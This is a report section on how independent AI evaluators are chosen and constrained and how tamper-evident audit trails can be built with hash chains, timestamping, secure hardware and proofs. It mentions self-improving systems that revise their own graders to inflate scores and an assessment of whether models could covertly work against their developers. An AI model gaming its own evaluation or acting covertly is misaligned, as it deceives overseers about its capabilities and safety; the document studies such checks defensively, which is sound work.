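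These objections call for different remedies. The Forum could close the employment gap by asking about the last four years and about any job talks. American accounting rules are stricter and require an auditor who seeks or receives a job offer from a client to report it and stop working on that client's audit. Donors' stakes would be easy to disclose if the donors agreed. But a disclosure form can't remove evaluators' hope of future access while the company being evaluated decides who gets it. Someone else would have to make that decision, or at least be able to overrule it.

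### The Forum's letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. The Forum responded within days with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It has five conditions:

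1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts. AI companies don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them for particular findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms. They can go directly to the company's board. Redaction has a time limit and protects only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
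4. Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that will survive such findings.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, including private conversations with employees.

The fourth condition comes closest to Bak-Coleman's point about future access. Secure funding would let an evaluator keep paying its staff after a harsh report, but the company could still decline to renew the arrangement. The letter contains no proposal to take the choice of evaluator away from the company.

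### Anthropic's outside reviewers and METR's staff

Anthropic has one set of rules for outsiders who review its risk reports and another arrangement for METR staff who work in its offices.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the rules for reviewers. Anthropic selects them after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't have relatives, romantic partners or housemates at the company. Going by Bak-Coleman's account, these rules on personal ties are stricter than AEF-1's, but the policy doesn't mention recent employment or job offers either.

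Anthropic also wants reviewers with reasons to be candid. For example, it would avoid teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. An evaluator that got 90% of its income from AI developers wouldn't fit that description, even though it could hardly afford to lose that income.

The reviewers get a copy of the report, with only legally necessary redactions, within a week of its submission to the board and trust. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving it. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They also assess whether the redactions in the public version were justified and whether the missing material affects their disagreements with Anthropic. This helps readers because the reviewers have seen text that the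 public version leaves out.

A review can arrive too late to affect a decision, since the board may have acted within those 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider the report, and may later require this. METR's review of part of the August 2026 risk report appeared on 5 November, so the public had only Anthropic's account for more than two months.

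Reviewers can also publish a record of the changes they make during a review. In May, METR (2026) published its original review of Anthropic's February risk report and an updated one, each with an appendix on how the two differed. Readers could therefore check whether METR had softened its criticism.

The embedded arrangement began in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have Anthropic equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

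But it can redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic had broader power over METR's November reports, from which it could remove any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information.

Redaction has affected some of METR's reports much more than others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, noted any redacted information that was important to its conclusions. In its review of the August risk report, METR described every redaction that mattered. The October assessment of Anthropic's research was heavily redacted. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. Readers of that assessment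 have to rely on METR's judgement far more than readers of the other two.

Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, with less access and more limited rights to publish than METR. Anthropic's stated conditions exclude evaluators who hold shares in the company, but don't obviously exclude business partners. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a multi-year commercial partnership under which Accenture trains its staff to use Claude and sells services built on it. This partnership is hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the company.

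### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. Ten days later, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, including that the company should have time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The programme followed on 16 November, when OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

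| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
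| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, starting in early December; no payment |

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. OpenAI also covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which will let readers distinguish questions Transluce never asked from those OpenAI prevented it from answering.

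OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask for intellectual property and other non-public information to be removed. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee. If Transluce found a serious problem in an internal model, the public might not learn about it, although the committee would.

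Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the Forum's letter two months earlier, so he accepted less than the letter's minimum. Transluce calls the pilot a first step and intends to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with details still to be settled. Accepting limited access and saying so is defensible, but OpenAI benefits from the announcement even if the fuller assessment never happens.

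Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence, but cannot request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of Apollo's work as essential.

Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing office rumours, but an employee's warning about something undocumented would reach the public only with the employer's agreement.

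Apollo can talk freely only to employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that employees point out things that evaluators have overlooked. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

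There is no settled standard, but Altman's promise set a fairly clear one, and the pilots fall short of it. Mowshowitz reaches the same verdict, though he welcomes the choice of assessors. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work for OpenAI, which seems right given that its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. He also repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. If both accounts are correct, Goodfire has had OpenAI's main rival as a backer and OpenAI as a potential buyer. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but readers of its findings should know about both ties.

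The main powers under these arrangements are as follows:

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who may redact | Who may delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's external reviewers | Anthropic, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval | Reviewers must leave out confidential information | The policy sets a 30-day target and gives Anthropic no right to delay |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, for any non-public information in the November reports | Anthropic has no veto, but METR has to wait for its redactions |
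| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request a delay |

Both companies choose their own evaluators, and the table shows only one outside check on that choice, the trust's approval. Anthropic's written policy gives reviewers more freedom than METR had in its November reports.

### How laboratories and company auditors identify themselves

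Other professions have long had rules for identifying who did a piece of work and who answers for it. ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, such as those that check drinking water for lead. It requires the laboratory to be a legal entity, or a defined part of one, that is legally responsible for its work. Each report must name the laboratory, the customer, the method, the place where the work was done and the person who authorised the report. If an outside supplier produced some of the results, the report must identify them.

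The laboratory also has to keep looking for threats to its impartiality, including threats from its own relationships or those of its staff. That wording is broad enough to include a pending job offer or the hope of repeat business. A separate accreditation body visits the laboratory and checks its competence to perform specific tests. A laboratory accredited to test for lead in water can't use that accreditation to support its results on pesticides.

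Accreditation would suit some AI evaluations better than others. An accreditor could check whether an organisation runs a fixed benchmark correctly, because two competent laboratories should get similar results. METR's judgement that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its AI-research threshold would be harder to assess, because it depended on confidential evidence with several plausible interpretations and there is no agreed method to check it against. For such work, knowing which people made the judgement is more important.

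Company audits are a closer comparison, because auditors also work inside the organisation they examine and have to interpret confidential records. Since 2017, a firm that audits a company listed in the United States has had to name the partner who led the audit. The firm files a form with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), usually within 35 days of the audit report appearing in a filing with the securities regulator. Each partner has a permanent identification number in a public database, so investors can look up which other companies' audits they led. The form also names any other accounting firm that did at least 5% of the work.

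Other American rules are meant to keep auditors independent of their clients. A lead partner must leave a client's audit after five years and stay away for another five. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief financial officer, the firm generally can't audit that client until a year has passed. The board's audit committee, rather than the managers whose accounts are being examined, appoints the auditor. But the company still pays the auditor, and auditors with all these safeguards have missed large frauds.

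An equivalent form for AI would take an evaluator an hour to complete. It would name the person who led the evaluation and every organisation that ran or graded a substantial share of the tests. It would also need fields for funding and ownership. Without them, the form would have missed OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, which was to pay for the benchmark and own its questions.

### A public list of lead auditors

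In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose something similar, a public tracker that names each leading developer's lead auditor. Today, anyone who wants to know who checks a company's safety claims has to piece it together from press releases and the evaluators' own websites. OpenAI has four assessors and Anthropic has at least three, so it may be unclear whether anyone is responsible for the assessment as a whole. A named lead auditor would have to answer for anything the other assessors' assignments leave out.

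A tracker would also make changes visible, so if a developer dropped its auditor after a critical report, outsiders would notice and could ask why. The proposal's other safeguards include standard contract terms, to keep developers from shopping around for the most accommodating auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own criteria, and call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

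For enforcement, the paper recommends an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw accreditation. It also sorts audits into four levels by how much they can establish. At the first, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. The tracker should list the audit's level beside the auditor's name, since "audited by METR" could otherwise describe anything from a review of a company's report to a full investigation.

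The paper has contributors from METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which would probably compete for the work it describes. That is a reason to have someone else run the tracker and the accreditation. It doesn't make the safeguards wrong, and several of them would constrain those organisations.

### What European and Illinois law require of an auditor

The European Union's AI Act has the clearest rule on independence. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether a company complies with the law when its documents don't settle the question. The Commission can appoint experts to do this on its behalf. They need relevant expertise, must be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively, and must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. An expert with ties to Anthropic therefore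 couldn't evaluate OpenAI's models, which closes the gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1.

The Commission also selects these experts, so they don't need the developer's goodwill to be invited back. Some may come from the Act's scientific panel, whose members must publicly declare their interests. For experts outside the panel, the Act requires only that they meet the three criteria above and leaves the selection procedure to more detailed rules.

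A draft of those rules would let evaluators inspect model weights and hosting infrastructure, and give them every level of access that the company gives its own employees, according to comments by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that supports the change. That would be much more than the ordinary API offers and well beyond what OpenAI has given its assessors.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice lets the developer choose its evaluator. A signatory must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate its model, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or an early search fails to find anyone suitable. Qualified evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, adequate information security and an agreement to protect confidential information. The developer must explain its choice of evaluator, or justify not having one, to the regulator,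 the AI Office. The regulator therefore has a record of who the evaluator is, though the public may not.

In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The organisations now embedded at those developers are natural candidates for these audits because they have the most relevant experience. Hiring them could create what accountants call a self-review threat, where auditors examine work they helped to produce. OpenAI's researchers are to use Goodfire's findings to make their models safer. If Goodfire audited OpenAI in 2028, it would partly be judging the results of its own advice.

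## What an audit trail must contain and how it is protected from tampering

An audit trail must contain enough to reconstruct an evaluation years later, when the people who ran it may have left and the company may prefer a different result. It must also be kept in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. Cryptography can expose almost any alteration, but it can't supply missing entries or correct entries that were false when they were made.

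### The fields of a change record

For every change to an evaluator, rubric or test suite, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) recommends documenting what changed, why, who authorised it, and the scores before and after on a fixed reference. The paper is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly revises its own prompts, code or training and keeps the revisions that score better. Some of these systems also revise their own grader, so scores can rise just because the grader has become more lenient. Marking one fixed set of answers with the old and new graders would reveal this, whereas a list of edits wouldn't.

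In a census of such studies up to 17 October 2026, the researchers found 114 that ran and evaluated an improvement process. Ninety of these described their own system as recursively self-improving, and in 14 of the 90 the system changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests. Eight of the 14 reported no fixed outside reference for the changes. The census didn't count how many recorded a reason or a name.

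These figures are approximate because an AI assistant did most of the coding, and no human checked most of its codes individually. A person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies and disagreed with the assistant on 177 of 900 entries. A third reader sided with the person on 174 of those. The assistant tended to be too generous. By its count, 60% of the self-described studies tested the final system on tasks not used to choose revisions, compared with 45% in the checked sample.

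Even when graders are checked against a fixed reference, a system can still influence its own score. In one of the systems, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, every replacement grader must first pass a check against fixed labels, but the panel that scores the system's mathematical proofs includes its own grader. Without that grader's vote, the system scored 4.03 against 4.08 for a human-engineered version, so its apparent lead disappeared. Chen and colleagues therefore want such scores reported with and without the system's own grader.

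The audit trail should also record repairs made by people. In a robotics experiment by Wang, an automated loop kept accepting new skills that had passed their tests, but the robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds. People repaired the harness about twice for every skill change the loop accepted, so a log of only the system's own edits would have left out most of the changes.

### Two older rules for amended records

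Laboratories and drug companies have followed rules on amended records for decades. ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory standard, covers changes to technical records, such as readings and calculations. The US regulation 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to keep.

| Question | ISO/IEC 17025 | 21 CFR Part 11 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the old data? | The laboratory keeps both the original and the amended version | A change must not obscure earlier information |
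| When did it change? | Date of the alteration | Date and time, stamped by the computer |
| Who changed it? | The staff responsible | The system logs the operator's actions, and signed records give the signer's name |
| What changed? | The record indicates the altered parts | The trail covers every entry that someone creates, modifies or deletes |
| Why? | Needed where appropriate in an amended report, but not for technical records | Not required here, though FDA rules for laboratory safety studies do require a reason |

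ISO/IEC 17025 has stronger requirements than Part 11 for what the record must contain. It requires enough information to repeat the test under conditions as close as possible to the original, and staff must record observations when they make them. Part 11 is stricter about who writes the audit trail, which the computer must generate independently of the operator, so a technician who changes a reading can't also choose the time on the entry.

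Neither rule requires a record of how a change affects other results. Correcting a reading in a water laboratory usually affects only one sample, but changing a rubric can affect every model the evaluator has scored. The change record for an AI evaluation therefore needs to include the comparison that Chen and colleagues recommend.

### A complete record of a threshold change

In this invented example, a company tests its models on 80 hacking tasks, and its safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least half of them. In October the company raises the threshold.

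| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 4 |
| Time of decision | 19 October 2026, 15:10 UTC |
| In force from | 26 October 2026 |
| Criterion | Hacking threshold, version 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Old text | "Stronger safeguards at 50% or more of the 80 tasks" |
| New text | "Stronger safeguards at 60% or more of the 80 tasks" |
| Reason | In a trial with 40 novices, a model scoring 55% helped no more than a search engine |
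| Evidence | Trial report, with the hash of the file |
| Proposed by | Jane Hill, head of security testing |
| Approved by | Board risk committee, 3 votes to 1; signed by Peter Marsh, chair |
| Results already seen | Model B scored 55% on 5 October |
| Effect on a fixed reference | Stored scores of Model A (41%) and Model B (55%): Model B needs safeguards under the old text, neither model under the new |
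| Decisions affected | Model B may launch without the stronger safeguards |
| Earlier verdicts | Model B's verdict of 5 October stays on file under version 1.0 |
| Hash of record 3 | 28 |

Changing a threshold doesn't change the scores, so the before-and-after comparison is of verdicts. Here it shows that the change exempted only one model from the safeguards, and the field above it shows that the committee already knew that model's score. The change may still be right, but a trial of forty novices is small, and a sceptical reader would ask to see the report and hear from the member who voted against the change.

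Without those two fields, the record would describe a modest adjustment backed by a study. A company also has the most reason to leave them blank, so a standard form should require them.

### How a hash chain exposes an altered record

The last field links the record to its predecessor. A hash of a single file reveals a change only to someone who has the old hash, and a company that stores the file and the hash together can replace both. In a hash chain, each hash also depends on the one before it:

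h(i) = H(record i, h(i−1))

H is the hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose output is usually written as 64 characters. To show the mechanism, this example uses a simpler function that multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the number in the new record, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Record | Original hash | Hash if record 1 contained 60% |
|---|---|---|
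| 1. 2 March: threshold set at 50% | 50 | 60 |
| 2. 8 June: Model A scores 41% | 91 | 21 |
| 3. 5 October: Model B scores 55% | 28 | 18 |

The second hash, for example, is 3 × 50 + 41 = 191, which leaves 91.

Suppose that instead of writing an honest record 4, the company changes 50% to 60% in record 1, as if Model B had never crossed the threshold. Anyone who recomputes the chain gets 60 where the stored hash is 50. If the company corrects that hash, record 2 no longer matches, since its hash should now be 21. Correcting record 2 breaks record 3, so one edit in March forces the company to replace every later hash.

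The toy function is easy to cheat, because a threshold of 150 would give the same first hash as 50. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

### Why the chain needs an outside witness

The company can still replace all the hashes. If it swaps 50, 91 and 28 for 60, 21 and 18, the new chain is consistent. Real hash functions don't prevent this, since a computer can rebuild a chain of a million records in seconds. Only someone who has an old hash that the company can't alter can detect the forgery from the chain.

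A timestamping service can provide independent evidence of when a hash existed. On 5 October the company sends the service the latest hash in its chain, 28. The service adds the time, signs the result and returns it, without seeing the records. If the company later presents a chain whose third hash is 18, it will have no October timestamp for that hash. The cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta worked out this approach around 1990. A company that grew out of their work printed a weekly hash in the New York Times, which a forger could not have changed without altering every library's copy of the newspaper.

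A timestamp protects only the records made before it. A company that gets one each month can still rewrite up to a month of records, so it should get one whenever it makes an important decision.

A dishonest company could also prepare two chains in March, one with a threshold of 50% and one with 60%, have both timestamped, and later show whichever was more convenient. A public append-only log, where anyone can add entries but nobody can remove them, makes this much harder. If the company has promised to log all its records there under its own name, outsiders can see both chains and ask why there are two. Web browsers already rely on such logs to catch wrongly issued website certificates.

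The log's operator could cheat too, by showing different versions of the log to different people. Independent monitors guard against this by comparing the versions they receive. They also require proof that each new version contains all of the previous one, unchanged.

These comparisons take little computation because the operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree. With 1,024 entries, the operator hashes each one, then hashes those hashes in pairs, which leaves 512. Repeating the pairing leaves 256, then 128, and after ten rounds in total, a single hash called the root, which the operator publishes.

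To prove that the log includes a particular entry, the operator supplies the ten hashes needed to recompute the root from that entry. The checker hashes the entry, combines the result with the first of the ten, hashes again, and repeats this with the rest. If the final value equals the published root, the entry was in the tree, and the checker hasn't had to see anyone else's records. With SHA-256 the ten hashes total 320 bytes, and a proof for a log of about a million entries needs only 20 hashes.

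### What a signature proves about a person

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other. Software combines the private key with the record to make the signature, and anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature on record 4 shows that someone with Peter Marsh's private key signed exactly that text. If anyone later changes 60% to 65% in the record, the check fails.

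The signature doesn't show that Marsh himself used the key. He may have lent it to an assistant, or an intruder may have stolen it. It also doesn't show that he read the record, that the committee had voted, or that he had authority to sign for the committee. The time in a signed record comes from the signer's own computer unless an outside service adds one.

Part 11 addresses some of these gaps with administrative rules. A company must verify a person's identity before issuing an electronic signature, and no two people may share one. Each signed record must state what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval. This rule would be useful in AI evaluation, where a name on a report can mean that the person ran the tests or only that they lead the department. An evaluator also needs a dated register of who held which key and role, because the signature of someone who has left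 should not approve a later change.

### Committing to a secret test

Evaluators keep many tests secret so that developers can't train on them, and developers keep their weights secret. Both can still commit to the test file or weights they used by publishing a hash. The evaluator publishes the hash of the test file before testing begins. An auditor with access to the file can later recompute the hash to check whether the evaluator replaced any questions between one model and the next.

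A hash alone does not hide a short secret. If a company publishes the hash of a file that contains only "threshold: 50%", an outsider can hash the same text with each whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it. It reveals the number later so that others can check the hash. For a large test, the evaluator can put each item in a Merkle tree, with its own random number, and publish only the root. It can then reveal a few sample items and prove that they belonged to the test without exposing the rest.

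South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, suggest that a developer could use such a hash to show progress on a private benchmark from one model to the next. They concede that a result on an unknown test means little on its own. The hash shows that two models were tested on the same questions, but a reader still has to trust someone else's judgment that the questions were worth asking.

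### Running the test in secure hardware

A published hash also can't show which model answered. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address this with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. Their procedure lets a developer and an auditor who distrust each other run a test together:

1. The sealed area starts from published software and creates a pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs a statement containing the hash of that software and the public key.
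2. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then encrypts the model for that key, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions.
3. The sealed area decrypts everything, runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. The hardware signs a second statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.
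5. When a customer later uses the model in another sealed area, that area checks the model's hash against the log and refuses to run a different one.

The last step deals with a problem that ordinary reports leave open, that of a company testing one build and selling another.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters on Amazon's Nitro hardware, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It was slow because this hardware runs models on ordinary processors, without a graphics chip (GPU). The sealed area produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. At the paper's prices, the sealed run cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU run's $0.12. The paper's introduction gives a cost ratio of 21.7, but that compares an unsealed ordinary processor with a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in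 sealing to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

Compression affects the audit as well as speed. The compressed model answered 51.4% of a set of knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the full model, though a shorter context length may account for some of the difference. The procedure can certify that the small model was made from the large one, but this doesn't make the small model's safety score valid for the large one. A developer that sells the full model should therefore have that model tested.

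Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the hardware, in this case Amazon. Researchers have found several ways to attack such systems, including by tampering with how memory is addressed. Running the same test on hardware from several makers would make a false result harder to fake. But it would also create more places where secrets could leak, since compromising one machine is enough to expose the weights.

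### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof is a short file that lets a checker confirm that a calculation was correct without trusting a hardware maker or seeing the private numbers involved. South and colleagues gave the first general demonstration of this for AI evaluations. In their method, the developer publishes a hash of its model's weights and, with each answer, a proof that a model with that hash produces that answer to that question. A checker can then count the correct answers and know that one fixed model gave them all.

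The obstacle was the time and storage needed to generate the proofs. For a language model with only 250,000 parameters, proving one token took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte key file. A test of 500 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would have taken 16 days on one machine, although several machines could share the work. Checking each proof took under three seconds.

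Proofs have since become far faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the performance figures that each system's developers report. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closest to proving an evaluation result. The auditor picks the test texts, and the model's developer proves that its committed weights reach a claimed score on them.

| System | Model | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
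| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds for one token |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds to process 2,048 tokens |
| *zkLLMPoT*, 2026 | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds to process 512 tokens |
| zkAgent | GPT-2, 124 million parameters or more | About 0.3 seconds per generated token |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.019 seconds per generated token |

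Xia and colleagues warn against ranking the systems by these figures because they use different hardware, number formats and levels of security. The difference in scale is still large. At *zkLLMPoT*'s speed, 500 texts of 512 tokens would take about 18 hours on one GPU, for a model 52,000 times larger than the one South and colleagues used. This estimate covers only the operations included in the proof.

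Checks that require less computation provide less certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the company running the model commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation in a Merkle tree, then reveals only those along a path through the network. For Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The file was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes. Checking one path can miss an error elsewhere, so this method suits frequent spot checks better than a single decisive test.

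All these figures are for a model that reads and writes text. An agent test also involves tools, websites and a grader, which a complete proof would have to cover too. South and colleagues describe the difficulty even for a simple coding test, where the proof must show that the model wrote the tokens in the right order and that the resulting program ran correctly. If an AI judge marks the answers, its calculation needs a separate proof. For now, secure hardware is more practical for most agent tests, but it requires trusting the hardware maker.

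### False entries and missing runs

None of these methods can verify that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If a technician records "internet access: off" while a cable is connected, the hash chain will preserve the mistake. Letting software write the entry helps when the software measures the condition itself, but it can't measure reasons or motives. A company can log an honest-sounding reason for raising a threshold and get it signed and timestamped, even if its actual reason was different.

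A log also omits any run that was never entered in it, such as tests of private variants that developers have not published. Chen and colleagues calculate the effect for a self-improving system that tries 99 revisions, none of which helps, and keeps any that beats the best score so far. If the scores contain ordinary random noise, the system will accept about four revisions on average, and its reported score will rise by about 2.5 standard deviations of that noise with no real improvement. A log of only the accepted revisions would look like steady progress, whereas a list of all 99 would give the reader a reason to doubt it.

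The evaluator can make missing results visible by numbering each run and logging the number before the run starts. If nobody publishes the result of run 17, the log will still list it. As with pre-registration, this works only if a third party controls access to the model or the test.

### When the log faithfully records a faulty test

The pipeline itself may also be wrong. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, documented this in their own work. They were checking five safety benchmarks by editing the questions and seeing how two small open-weight models responded. A change of layout should leave a model's answers alone, while a change in what the question is about should usually alter them. They compared the two effects as a ratio:

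ratio = effect of changing the subject / effect of superficial edits

They set the bottom of the fraction to at least 0.01, and a high ratio counted in the benchmark's favour. Several faults distorted the results:

- One layout edit never reached the models. On two benchmarks, every supposedly edited prompt was identical to the original. A check had put the rate at 0.2% and 1.8%, because it examined prompts built by an older part of the program.
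- On one benchmark, the program could read only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong.
- While repairing the first fault, the researchers added another. The new grader looked only at the most probable next tokens and treated any answer outside that list as impossible. The measured effect of superficial edits dropped to exactly zero.

A zero on the bottom makes a benchmark look excellent. If changing the subject has an effect of 0.10 and superficial edits have an effect of 0.05, the ratio is 2. With the bug, it becomes 0.10 / 0.01, or 10. (These effects are invented.)

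The ratio could also be misread. The benchmark BBQ tests for social bias by changing which group a question mentions, and a fair model should answer the same way each time. BBQ's ratio is then low, which looks like a defect in the benchmark even if the code is corrected.

Li and colleagues found the grader bug only by inspecting the raw probabilities after a rerun. A reader couldn't have detected it from the final numbers, and secure hardware would still have certified that this code ran on these models. The researchers now propose six checks before anyone relies on such an audit. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could reach the top grade, because two of the six checks were still only proposals. One team's experience with two models can't show how common these faults are, but it is a good reason to log evidence that the pipeline worked, such as how many prompts an edit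 actually changed and whether the grader rejected an answer known to be wrong.

### How long companies must keep the records

A hash is useless without the file it was computed from, and keeping the files is a burden. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* notes that a complete trail for a large project can take up terabytes and may expose proprietary techniques. Companies therefore tend to keep only what the law requires, which varies a good deal.

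In Europe, the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires companies that sign it to keep a detailed description of their model evaluations, including results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must keep records about serious incidents for at least five years. The Code's transparency chapter also requires them to keep earlier versions of their model documentation for at least ten years, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*.

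The ten-year rule requires a description of the tests, so a company could meet it without keeping raw logs. Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, which would include many threshold decisions, but the Code doesn't specify for how long. They don't have to keep this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. A file compiled after a regulator's request is much weaker evidence than a record made when the decision was made. According to the Code's preamble, information about incidents "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company notices the problem, and information about decisions can be lost in the same ways.

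New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. An early text of the RAISE Act from the New York State Senate would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 still required records detailed enough to repeat the tests, according to the National Law Review. But her signature depended on amendments that brought the law closer to California's, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

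The transparency and reporting rules in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer include a duty to keep test records. Under the narrower duty that remains, a developer that blacks out part of a document it must publish has to keep the missing information for five years. The state's Department of Financial Services can issue further rules, so the duty to keep test records could return.

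Suppose a company releases a model in early 2027 and withdraws it in early 2033. Under the early text, the company would have had to keep its test records until 2038. Under the EU Code, it must keep a description of the tests until 2037. Under the amended New York law, it could delete the blacked-out parts of its 2027 report in 2032, while customers were still using the model.

### Who may see them

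Under the EU Code, the full evaluation records go to the AI Office on request, and the public may get only a summary. The European Commission's powers to demand information from developers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

New York also limits public access to these records. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries, along with reports of safety incidents, are exempt from public-records requests, though the state may share them with other government bodies, including the attorney general. From 2028, the Department of Financial Services must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymised incident totals. When a developer blacks out part of a published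 document, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division for outside audits. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, and everyone else would get a summary or redacted version. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a log of hacking tests may contain working attacks.

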